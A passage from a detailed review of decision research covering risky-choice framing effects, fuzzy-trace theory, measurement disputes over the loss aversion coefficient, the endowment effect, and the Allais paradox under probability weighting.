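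In *"Exactly"*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated this experiment with about 98 people per group. They found a strong framing effect despite the added word (p < 0.001). They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs a version with "exactly" in class every year. Across two years and 250 people, 63% chose the sure option in the gain version and 25% in the loss version. Mandel replied at length on his own website.

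Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2015), in *Framing Effects are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, trained participants to fill in the missing part of each option, so that they understood saving 200 people to mean that the other 400 would die. They quizzed participants before and after the framing problems and excluded from the analysis anyone who had not adopted this reading. The framing effect persisted among the rest.

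Choices about money give another reason to doubt that ambiguous numbers explain framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone reads a sure sum in a monetary gamble as a minimum. Yet people also respond to framing in the 1979 problems that start with a gift of 1,000 or 2,000, a result that Ruggeri and colleagues replicated in all 19 countries. Ambiguous numbers may well enlarge the effect in the disease problem, but framing effects do not seem to require them.

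### Fuzzy-trace theory and the deleted outcomes

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which explains framing without a value function or probability weights. According to the theory, people store numerical information in several forms at once, from the exact figures to a bare gist such as "some" or "none", and choose using the simplest form that distinguishes the options. In the gain version of the disease problem, the sure option becomes "some people are saved" and the gamble becomes "some people are saved, or none are". Only the gamble could leave nobody saved, so people prefer the sure option. In the loss version, the options become "some people die" and "some people die, or nobody does", and people prefer the gamble because it might avoid any deaths.

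*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* applies this reasoning to the Allais paradox, the problem in which Maurice Allais first described the certainty effect. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Only the gamble could pay nothing. If an 89% chance of $1 million is replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, either could pay nothing, so the contrast between some money and none disappears. Many people then switch to the option with the larger prize.

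The theory also predicts that framing effects increase with age, because it holds that they come from gist and that people rely on gist more as they grow up. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* reports an experiment with preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children attended to differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while the older children showed one.

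Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory make different predictions when part of the gamble is left out. In prospect theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so deleting "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, the choice depends on that phrase. Without it, both options reduce to "some people are saved", so the framing effect should vanish. Both theories predict a large effect when the other half of the gamble is deleted and only the zero outcome remains.

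In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner tested these predictions on 558 people from the United States, Germany and other parts of Europe, using four scenarios about environmental problems. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. The table shows the share who chose the gamble.

| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner: gain version | Kühberger and Tanner: loss version | Zhou and colleagues: gain version | Zhou and colleagues: loss version |
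|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the zero outcome left | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

In both studies the framing effect disappeared when the zero outcome was left out of the options' wording, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues found the same in two further studies of about 900 people each, in which they varied the probabilities and expected values.

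Their results for the complete gamble also fit prospect theory poorly. In one scenario, a drug could either save 10 sick children for certain or give all the children a chance of being saved. The researchers raised that chance from 25% to 72% and reduced the number of children to keep the expected value the same. With the 1992 parameters, the gamble's value should fall from 0.98 to 0.73 of the sure gain's value, so people should choose the gamble less often. Instead, the share choosing it in the gain version rose from 46% to 57%, and the probability had no significant effect on choices overall. Changing the gamble's expected value from about 20% below the sure option's to about 20% above it also made little difference. However, each participant answered every variant, so some may have repeated an earlier answer without looking closely at the numbers.

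The deletion tests are stronger evidence against prospect theory than for fuzzy-trace theory, because the "at least" explanation also predicts that the framing effect will vanish when the zero outcome is deleted. Without that outcome, "a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" does not rule out that some people will be saved anyway, so the gamble is as open-ended as the sure option. A defender of prospect theory could argue that the theory was never meant to cover what readers infer from incomplete text, but then it makes no prediction about these tests.

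In 2018, Broniatowski and Reyna turned fuzzy-trace theory into a formal model and tested it on 16 variations of framing problems and related choices. The model also allows for differences in how much people monitor their own thinking and how strongly rewards attract them. It needs rules for phrases such as "400 people will not be saved", and DeKay (2026) points out in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that these rules oddly imply that saving nobody is better than failing to save some people. This is because the model treats "none saved" as a special case of "some saved", and ranks "some saved" above "some not saved".

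### How 81 comparisons arise

In 2015, Tombu and Mandel proposed a simpler explanation, the explicated valence account, in which people respond to whether the text of an option is positive, negative or mixed. In the standard gain version, the sure option mentions only a good outcome and the gamble mentions a good and a bad one, so the sure option sounds better. In the loss version, the sure option mentions only a bad outcome and the gamble still mentions both, so the gamble sounds better.

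DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this account into a score. An option whose text mentions nothing but the good aspect scores +1, one that mentions nothing but the bad aspect scores −1, and a complete description scores 0. The preference for the gamble depends on the gamble's score minus the sure option's score, and the predicted framing effect is:

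predicted effect = (score difference in the loss version − score difference in the gain version) / 2

In the standard disease problem, the score difference is 0 − 1 = −1 in the gain version and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the loss version, so the predicted effect is 1.

The sure option and the gamble can each mention the good aspect, the bad aspect or both. That makes nine possible versions in the gain frame and nine in the loss frame, so there are 81 ways to measure a framing effect by comparing a gain version with a loss version. The two versions mention the same aspects in only nine of these, which DeKay and Dou call matched comparisons. The standard disease problem is mismatched, because its sure option mentions only the good aspect in one version and only the bad aspect in the other.

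DeKay and Dou tested all 18 versions on 906 online participants and 521 students. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, with the same type of description in each. DeKay repeated the experiment in 2024 with 1,697 American adults. This sample closely resembled the US population in gender, race, region and income, but was better educated. The table gives six of the 81 comparisons from this larger sample, with the wording adapted to the 600 people in the original disease problem.

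| Sure option (gain / loss) | Gamble (gain / loss) | Predicted effect | Chose gamble, gain | Chose gamble, loss | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / 400 die | 2/3 chance none saved / 1/3 chance none die | 2 | 11% | 82% | +71 |
| 200 saved / 400 die (standard problem) | both outcomes | 1 | 24% | 48% | +24 |
| 200 saved / 400 die | 1/3 chance 600 saved / 2/3 chance 600 die | 0 | 37% | 30% | −7 |
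| both aspects | both outcomes | 0 | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | both outcomes | −1 | 35% | 26% | −10 |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | 1/3 chance 600 saved / 2/3 chance 600 die | −2 | 62% | 21% | −41 |

(Gaps may differ slightly from the rounded percentages.)

The underlying numbers are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 71 points in the usual direction to 41 points in the reverse direction. The scores and several versions of fuzzy-trace theory predict this pattern well. Prospect theory does not, because it does not specify whether "400 people will not be saved" counts as a gain or a loss.

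The pattern also matters when comparing framing studies, because a researcher who shortens the gamble to save space, or describes a sure gain with the word "not", may unintentionally make the effect much larger or reverse it.

### The effect that remains

Differences in what the options mention do not fully explain the framing effect. The predicted effect is zero in all nine matched comparisons, but seven showed a significant effect in DeKay's data. The comparison in which both options are complete bears most directly on description invariance. In terms of the original problem, one group reads that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, while the other reads that 200 people will not die and 400 will die. Both groups also see both outcomes of the gamble.

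DeKay and Dou had found an effect in this comparison, but with only 97 people, and they had always listed the sure option first, which can enlarge framing effects. DeKay therefore assigned many more people to it, 477 in the final sample, and randomised the order of the options. Participants took the gamble in 25.0% of choices in the gain version and 34.9% in the loss version (odds ratio 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.5). This gap of 10 percentage points is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for the standard wording in the same study. Matching and completing the descriptions therefore removes more than half of the effect but not all of it. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios and with either option listed first. Most people chose the sure option under both wordings.

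Mandel and several others had found no effect with complete descriptions. DeKay suggests that this may be due to differences in participants or procedures, or to the small size of the earlier studies, which typically had fewer than 100 people in this comparison. Sample size alone may explain it, because with 50 people per version and one choice each, a study would detect a true gap of 10 percentage points only about one time in five.

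DeKay's explanation is that "not saved" sounds less bad than "none saved", and "do not die" sounds less good than "none die". He adds to the scores a factor f that shrinks the weight of these negations in the sure option. The data give f = 0.61. A complete sure option then scores +0.39 in the gain version and −0.39 in the loss version, instead of 0 in both. The complete gamble still scores 0, so the predicted framing effect is (0.39 + 0.39) / 2 = 0.39, or about two fifths of the standard one. The observed gap of 10 points is 42% of the standard 24-point gap.

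A close fit is expected when f comes from the same data, and DeKay had not planned this analysis in advance. The stronger evidence is that the same value of f also removed the unexplained effect from the 2024 data. Remaining ambiguity could also contribute, since 24% of Mandel's participants still read the number as "at least" when the sure option was complete. However, that reading makes little sense when the two numbers add up to everyone at risk.

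### Can it be rational to respond to a frame?

The remaining effect looks like a plain violation of description invariance. It may not be a mistake, though, because two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie, who made this argument in 2006, call this "information leakage". Speakers do not pick their words at random, so listeners can learn something from the wording.

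Speakers are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants were given a full cup and an empty cup and poured water from one into the other. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup". Speakers' wording also reveals their opinions. In another experiment, people describing a research team to its manager were more likely to mention its number of successful projects if the team was strong than if it was weak. A manager who gives more money to a team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50 may therefore be responding to real information in the wording.

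McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Leong and others (2017) that tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. Participants valued a basketball player more if they read that he had made 40% of his shots than if they read that he had missed 60%. Those who read "made" also tended to guess that typical players make fewer shots than those who read "missed" did. The researchers then showed new participants both of the player's percentages, along with a guess from the first group. The new participants valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made". In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller framing effect for the player but the usual one for a medical treatment.

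This is good evidence that leakage contributes to attribute framing, but the explanation is much harder to extend to the disease problem, where the same frame applies to both options. If "saved" suggests that the speaker is optimistic about the sure option, it suggests the same about the gamble, so it is unclear why a listener should prefer the sure option. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, nobody has established the link for risky choices.

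The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects for a different reason. He argues that people often have conflicting values, and that a rational person should be able to consider a decision through several frames to see which option each value supports. If the conflict remains unresolved, different frames may bring out different reasons, and choosing differently under each need not be an error. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar argument about the disease problem. Someone might want to guarantee that at least some people survive, but also want to keep the chance that everybody does. If their values don't determine which matters more, neither choice is wrong.

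Bermúdez's account permits a framing effect without explaining it. The fact that two reasons are balanced does not imply that the word "die" will push people towards the gamble. Bermúdez applies the account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple risky-choice effects. The ability he has in mind also involves moving between frames, whereas a participant in the usual experiment sees only one. Deleting half of a gamble's description also seems unlikely to make people consider a new value, yet deletions of this kind produced some of the largest swings in DeKay's data.

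Kahneman and Tversky thought that participants should decide whether the two versions call for the same answer. They wrote in 1984 that respondents who saw their conflicting answers still wished to be consistent, but they gave no figures. Frisch (1993) found that among participants who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that people should treat the two versions the same.

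McKenzie and colleagues have since shown both versions of a slightly modified disease problem to the same people, in an experiment not yet published in full. The sure option was chosen by 71% in the gain version and 55% in the loss version. The participants then rated how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently, from −3 to 3. The average was 1.3 among people who had done so and 0.1 among the rest. Reading arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed these ratings. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people who have just given two different answers have some motive to call that reasonable. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) approached the question differently and got rather different results.

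## Measuring loss aversion: estimates and disputes

Because lambda matters only when a choice involves both gains and losses, researchers mostly estimate it from mixed gambles, such as a coin flip to win one sum or lose another. On average, people accept these gambles only when they could win noticeably more than they could lose. But published averages of lambda range from 1.3 to almost 2, and some experiments find no loss aversion for sums of $20 or less.

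### From a coin flip to a number

Suppose that someone refuses to risk $10 on a coin flip unless the prize is at least $20. At $20 the gamble is worth exactly as much to this person as doing nothing, so its gain and its loss must cancel out:

w⁺(0.5) · 20^a = λ · w⁻(0.5) · 10^a

λ = [w⁺(0.5) ÷ w⁻(0.5)] · 2^a

Here a is the exponent of the value function, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses. If value is proportional to money (a = 1) and the two weights are equal, lambda is 2. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, lambda is 1.84, because $20 is then worth less than twice as much as $10. The 1992 weighting formulas give a 50% chance a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, which lowers lambda further to 1.71. The person behaves the same way in all three calculations, so two studies can report different lambdas for people who bet identically.

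Some researchers fit separate exponents for gains and losses, which creates a worse problem because lambda then depends on the currency unit. With an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and equal weights, the same coin flip gives a lambda of 1.38 when the amounts are entered in dollars and 0.87 when they are entered in cents. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, warn that lambda has no unique value when the exponents differ.

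Few experiments look for the exact point of indifference. In the popular list method, people accept or reject each of a series of gambles with the same prize and growing losses. Someone who accepts a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $25, but rejects one that wins $100 or loses $50, has a lambda between 2 and 4 if value is linear. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, record the lower figure, 2, following earlier work by Kellen Mrkva and colleagues.

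This choice matters a good deal when the list is coarse. In one of Zeif and Yechiam's studies, only 27% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $100, yet the median lambda was 1.00, which means no loss aversion. The next smaller loss on the list was $50. Anyone who accepted that gamble but refused the $100 one was given a lambda of 1, although their actual lambda could have been anything up to 2. The choices themselves are therefore worth looking at as well as the lambdas.

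### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In their published meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient, lambda, from 150 articles. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) estimated only 1.31 in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) reported 1.49 for consumers' choices between brands, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies.

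| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Source of the lambdas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles, of any kind | As reported by each article | 1.955 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 estimates from 17 articles on mixed lotteries | Recalculated from the raw data with one model | 1.31 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 estimates from 33 studies of brand choice | As reported, averaged as logarithms | 1.49 to 1.73 |

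Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated lambda. About half of their studies were laboratory experiments, and the rest included field experiments, travel surveys, stock prices, television game shows and one study of monkeys. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on mixed lotteries whose raw data they could obtain. In research on brand choice, a loss is typically a price above the one the shopper had in mind, so those estimates are weak evidence about gambling.

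The averages also differ because lambda cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very loss-averse people can pull a mean far above the typical value. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and another who does the opposite. Their lambdas are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though their biases cancel out. Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median lambda for the same participants in 85 cases. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

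In their online appendix, Brown and colleagues analysed each type of estimate separately. The average lambda was 2.40 for studies that reported the mean participant, 1.73 for those that reported the median participant, and 1.84 for those that fitted a single lambda to everyone's choices together. The headline figure of 1.955 mixes all three, and 1.7 is the better guess for a typical participant. Averaging logarithms, as Neumann and Böckenholt did, also reduces the influence of very high values.

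This still leaves a gap between 1.7 and 1.31. Walasek and colleagues removed one source of disagreement by recalculating every lambda with the same formula, but they had only 19 estimates and depended on which researchers had kept and shared their data. Brown and colleagues have far broader coverage, but their results are affected by the faults of the original experiments. If a common way of asking the question inflates lambda, averaging hundreds of such experiments will not remove the inflation. Both groups find an average above 1, but they differ on how often individual estimates are significantly above 1. This was true of 305 of the 419 estimates for which Brown and colleagues had a margin of error but, according to Zeif and Yechiam, of only six of the 19 in Walasek and colleagues' meta-analysis.

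Selective publication could have raised all three averages. Researchers usually check for it by testing whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. That check works badly here, because high estimates of lambda tend to have large margins of error even when researchers publish everything. Brown and colleagues therefore compared published with unpublished papers. Lambda was about 0.25 lower in the unpublished ones, with an interval from 0.67 lower to 0.15 higher.

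They concluded from a similar figure in their working paper that 1.7 is a lower bound for the true average. That seems optimistic, because they had only 20 unpublished papers, and results that nobody wrote up may be lower still. Neumann and Böckenholt also found less loss aversion in unpublished studies.

The narrow interval around 1.955 is for the average lambda across the literature, and individual results vary much more. Less than 1% of the variation between estimates is due to sampling error, and most of the rest is variation between papers. The distribution Brown and colleagues fitted implies that 95% of papers would have a lambda between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. In the working paper, the many features they recorded, including the type of participants, the rewards and the formula, explained only about 14% of the differences.

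### Does the list of gambles create the effect?

The set of gambles that each person saw is hard to code in a meta-analysis. Many experiments offer larger gains than losses because researchers assume people will refuse most even bets. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart argued in 2015 that this design could itself produce loss aversion. On their account, people judge an amount by how it ranks among the amounts they have recently seen. If losses run up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss and a $20 gain are each halfway up their range. A person who compared only ranks would want a $20 gain to risk a $10 loss, and would appear to have a lambda of 2. Walasek and Stewart reported that loss aversion disappeared when the two ranges were equal and reversed when the losses had the wider range.

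Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that people in the different conditions had faced different gambles, so their lambdas were not comparable. When they looked only at the gambles that all the conditions shared, loss aversion no longer disappeared or reversed. In their reply, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart maintained that the range does affect which gambles people accept. But they conceded that lambda, which both sides had been estimating, is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

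Zeif and Yechiam put the same gamble on different lists in their experiments. They recruited about 400 people online for each of six studies. The first used Mrkva and colleagues' original materials, with a prize of $6 and mostly smaller losses, and 22.8% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. In the second, the losses were evenly spread around the prize, from $4 to $8, and 50.7% accepted that gamble. For an even chance of winning or losing $100, acceptance rose from 6.8% on the original list to 27% on one with losses of up to $175.

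These comparisons use the same gamble, as André and de Langhe require, but they are imperfect because they run across two studies and some of the instructions also changed. Still, the jump from 23% to 51% is large. It supports the claim that the surrounding gambles matter, but not that they are the whole explanation, because most people still refused to risk losing $100 to win $100 when the list was balanced.

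Unbalanced lists also make careless answers look like loss aversion. On one list that Mrkva and colleagues used, each of four gambles offered a win of $100 or a loss, which was $10, $25, $50 or $100. Refusing all four counts as a lambda of 10, and accepting only the gamble with the $10 loss counts as 4. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers would produce an average lambda of 3.47.

The order of the gambles has a smaller effect. The average lambda was 1.59 when the losses on the original $6 list grew steadily from one question to the next, and 1.32 when the same questions came in random order. Zeif and Yechiam suspect that some people treat a steadily worsening list as a test and pick the best gamble on it.

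### Small stakes

Loss aversion is most useful as an explanation when the stakes are small. Expected utility theory can explain why a person would refuse a coin flip that wins $15,000 or loses $10,000, because sums of that size change how much further money matters. It can't easily explain why someone would refuse the same flip for $15 or $10, because a utility curve that bends sharply enough to produce that refusal would also imply absurd caution about large sums. A constant lambda can explain the refusal without that implication, because it weights losses relative to gains by the same factor at any stakes.

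Eldad Yechiam has argued for some years that the evidence for loss aversion is poor when losses are small. Yechiam (2018) concludes that researchers read too much into the early findings. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, quotes his point that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for loss aversion in 1979 without having reported any experiments to support it. Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with a very large sample. They offered coin flips that won €6 or lost between €2 and €7, along with larger hypothetical investments. The average lambda was above 1 in every study, including those with small losses, and above 2.25 in most.

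Zeif and Yechiam reproduced that result with the original lists but got a different one with balanced lists in random order. The table shows how many people accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same amount.

| Amount to win or lose | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|
| $6, original list | 22.8% |
| $6, balanced list | 50.7% |
| $6, balanced list, real money | 68.5% |
| $10, balanced list | 63.8% |
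| $20, balanced list | 49.8% |
| $40, balanced list | 34.5% |
| $100, balanced list | 33.5% |

On the balanced lists, roughly half or more of the participants took the gamble at stakes of up to $20, although people with a lambda of 2 would refuse it. At $40 and $100, two thirds refused. The average lambda was 1.16 for gambles with a $40 prize and 1.54 across the studies with a $100 prize.

The study with real money is less decisive than it looks. Participants received $8 at the start and could lose no more than that, so they may have felt that they were gambling with the researchers' money. The study's average lambda of 0.64 also exaggerates their willingness to take risks. The largest loss on the list was $8, so the lowest lambda the list can measure is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The average is lower than that only because the scoring rule gives a zero to people who accepted every gamble.

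Mrkva and colleagues acknowledge in their article's title that loss aversion "has moderators", meaning that its strength varies with the person and the situation. FORRT records Zeif and Yechiam's replication as mixed. The balanced lists do show that the single lambda many applications use for bets of any size is wrong for bets of a few dollars.

### Inertia and regret

People who turn down a gamble also leave things as they are, so if they prefer not to act, they will look loss averse. David Gal began to suspect this in 2003, when he repeated a well-known experiment on owning and selling mugs. He got the usual result but noticed that most participants didn't care much about the mugs either way, according to the science magazine Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021). In 2018 he and Derek Rucker argued that inertia could explain much of the supposed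 evidence for loss aversion. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, agrees that the evidence from ownership and sticking with the status quo is ambiguous, but thinks risky bets may provide a better case for loss aversion.

In one of the comments published alongside Gal and Rucker's article, Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz accepted that loss aversion depends on circumstances but saw no reason to give up the concept. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides expect losses to weigh more in some settings than in others. They disagree about whether loss aversion should count as a general principle with exceptions.

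Inertia measurably affects bets. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, reported that small changes to the framing of a task can make apparent loss aversion disappear. According to Undark, the changes in their six experiments included the size of the stakes and which option preserved the status quo.

Zeif and Yechiam tested the effect of the status quo directly. In one study, half the participants could accept or reject each gamble, while the other half chose between the gamble and an option labelled "get 0", so that neither choice amounted to doing nothing. For the $6 gambles, the average lambda was 1.00 with the accept-or-reject wording and 0.84 with the "get 0" wording, a real but modest difference. Inertia cannot explain why two thirds of people refused the $100 gamble in the table above, because everyone in that study had the "get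 0" wording.

Another possibility is that people avoid risks because they expect to regret them. *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy* (Wagner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lisa Posey and her colleagues tested both regret and loss aversion. They gave 228 people $17 each and asked them to choose repeatedly between two gambles. Each gamble had a 75% chance of paying its higher amount. For example, one gamble might always win $7 or lose $7, while the other started out worse and improved each round, from winning $0 or losing $7 to winning $1 or losing $6, and so on.

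To isolate regret, the researchers varied what participants would find out afterwards. In one condition they learned the outcomes of both gambles, and in another only the outcome of the one they had chosen. A person who dreads regret should prefer a choice that keeps them from learning the outcome of the gamble they rejected. Women were 6 percentage points more likely to avoid a gamble they might regret, while men's choices did not change. The possibility of loss had a larger effect, making people 10 points more likely to avoid the improving gamble (15 points for women and 8 for men).

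Inertia doesn't easily explain why people would switch just when the possible loss disappears, and a high lambda doesn't fully explain it either. In the example, the fixed gamble can lose $7. With linear value and no probability weighting, a person with a lambda of 1 would switch when the improving gamble could win $6 or lose $1, and a person with a lambda of 2 would switch a round earlier to escape the possible $7 loss. Waiting until no loss is possible looks less like a steeper value curve than like a special dislike of losing anything, which would require a jump at zero that prospect theory's formulas don't contain.

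### The endowment effect

Outside gambling, the best-known evidence for loss aversion is the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In an experiment at Cornell University, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students but not others. The owners asked roughly twice as much for a mug as the others would pay. If giving up the mug is a loss and getting it is a gain, this ratio resembles a lambda of 2.

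Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between selling and buying prices comes from misunderstandings of the procedure. People used to haggling may ask high prices and offer low ones even when the experiment gives them no reason to. When Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing rule, provided paid practice and kept answers anonymous, owners and non-owners valued mugs about equally. In 2011, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden replied that the same procedure still left a gap when the goods were lottery tickets. So misunderstanding seems to explain some endowment effects but not all. Experience may matter too, as John List found much smaller effects among seasoned traders.

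Even a real gap between selling and buying prices may not come from loss aversion. If it did, people who show a large endowment effect should also refuse risky bets. Mrkva and colleagues found this pattern, with a correlation of 0.55 between a person's lambda and the size of their price gap. Zeif and Yechiam found a correlation of only 0.16 when they measured lambda with balanced gambles in random order. Their 400 participants asked 1.73 times as much for a lottery ticket as they would pay for it, yet their average lambda for the $6 gambles was 0.91. Evidently, people can show an endowment effect without being loss averse about small bets.

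However, the lottery ticket makes that result hard to interpret. It offered a 1% chance of winning 20 experimental dollars, so its expected value was 0.20 experimental dollars. On average, participants asked for 4.28 to sell it and offered 2.47 to buy it, both more than ten times its expected value. Since 100 experimental dollars were worth one real dollar, these prices amounted to a few cents. Participants may have set them carelessly, which would weaken any correlation.

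Brown and colleagues left most studies of this kind out of their meta-analysis, because the original researchers had not set out to estimate lambda and had not specified the assumptions needed to do so. Excluding them seems right. The ratio of selling price to buying price usefully describes how people trade, but it measures lambda only if misunderstanding, bargaining habits and inertia do not affect the prices.

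### How people differ

A mean lambda near 2 could mean that nearly everyone is moderately loss averse, or that some people are very cautious while others weigh gains more than losses. The evidence favours the second explanation. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues reviewed seven earlier lottery experiments and one from *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026). On average, 22% of participants were gain-seeking (lambda below 1). Campos-Mercade and colleagues report that Chapman's team classified as many as 59% of the general US population as gain-seeking. These attitudes were stable over time and correlated with stock-market investment, gambling and financial shocks outside the experiment.

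This contrast between students and the public does not match the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which found no clear difference between the two and, if anything, a slightly higher lambda in general samples. Those general samples were not necessarily representative of the public, so a survey designed to be representative deserves more weight on this point. The survey also suggests that research based largely on university students may overstate how common loss aversion is.

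Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured the differences with work instead of bets. They asked 500 people from the subject pool of a University of California laboratory how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as 20 cents a row. Others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents, which the participant would learn only after finishing the work. The researchers assumed that people compare what they earn with what they expected to earn, so an uncertain rate exposes them to disappointment. They modelled the effective rate of pay as:

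average rate − 0.25 · (λ − 1) · (high rate − low rate)

When the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 cents, a person with a lambda of 2 should work as hard as they would for a certain 15 cents, and a person with a lambda of 1 as hard as for 20 cents. A person with a lambda of 0.5 should work as hard as for 22.5 cents, which is harder than they would work for the certain rate.

Among the 453 people whose answers allowed an estimate, the average lambda was 1.65. About 71% were loss averse and 29% gain-seeking. Campos-Mercade and colleagues combine this result with a second experiment, in which 1,024 people could exchange goods, and summarise the split as roughly three quarters loss averse and one quarter gain-seeking. The average of 1.65 is not directly comparable with a lambda from the simple coin-flip formula. In the model used for this estimate, someone with a lambda of 1.65 would want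 a prize of about $20 to risk $10, like the person in the opening example.

Some of this variety must be measurement error, even with 30 answers per person. Only 39% of the individual estimates showed significant loss aversion and 11% significant gain-seeking, while the other half were not significantly different from neutral. To test whether the estimates predicted behaviour, Campos-Mercade and colleagues changed how much the same people could expect to earn. Participants always had a 50% chance of being paid by the row. In one condition, they also had a 45% chance of receiving $20 regardless of their work and a 5% chance of receiving nothing. In the other, those two chances were swapped. When people expect more, low earnings feel like a loss, so loss-averse people should work harder and gain-seeking people less hard.

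On average, people offered about 26% more work when the chance of the $20 was high. The increase tended to be larger for people with higher lambdas, but the correlation was only 0.18. The model predicts that gain-seeking people will respond in the opposite direction to loss-averse people. They did so in one of the two experiments, but in the other they responded in the same direction, only less strongly. Individual lambdas therefore help predict behaviour across a group, but they don't predict any one person's behaviour well.

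Researchers have had limited success predicting lambda from a person's characteristics. Mrkva and colleagues found that older people were more loss averse. Gupta and Mukherjee, in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, found that loss aversion declined slightly with age when they used people's ages in years, but found no difference when they compared age groups. Zeif and Yechiam found lower lambdas among men than women for $100 investments but not for $6 bets.

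So an average near 2 is rather weak evidence about an individual. It is a reasonable first guess at how a group of students will respond to a mixed bet for a substantial sum when the experimenter uses a conventional list of gambles. For a particular person, the sensible range includes values below 1, and for a bet of a few dollars, 1 is a better guess than 2. To learn more, a researcher has to ask that person about many bets, in random order, with gains and losses of similar size. Even thirty answers may not be enough to tell whether the person is loss averse.

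## Laboratory tests of probability weighting

The case for probability weighting began with two pairs of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In each pair, many people make a combination of choices that expected utility theory rules out. Later experiments have often but not reliably found both patterns, and economists disagree about how much of the evidence is noise.

### The Allais paradox and the common ratio effect

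Allais's first example consists of two choices.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million francs for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100 million | 10% chance of 500 million |

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. This is the Allais paradox, also known as the common consequence effect. The second choice only replaces an 89% chance of 100 million, which both options share, with an 89% chance of nothing. In expected utility theory the shared part cancels out, so changing it cannot matter. If the utility of nothing is zero, the two preferences imply:

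First choice: u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), so 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500)

Second choice: 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100)

Decision weights can satisfy both conditions, though no utility function can. Under the 1992 formula, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. A person can therefore give up a lot to remove a 1% risk of getting nothing, yet care little about an extra 1% chance of a prize in the second choice.

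With these weights, a person shows the Allais pattern if the larger prize is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to them as the smaller one. Allais's own prizes fall outside that range under the standard parameters. An exponent of 0.88 makes 500 million worth 4.1 times as much as 100 million, so the theory predicts that a typical person will gamble both times. Prospect theory can explain his original example only if the value curve is also much flatter for millions than for the sums in the 1992 experiment. It explains Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, without that adjustment.

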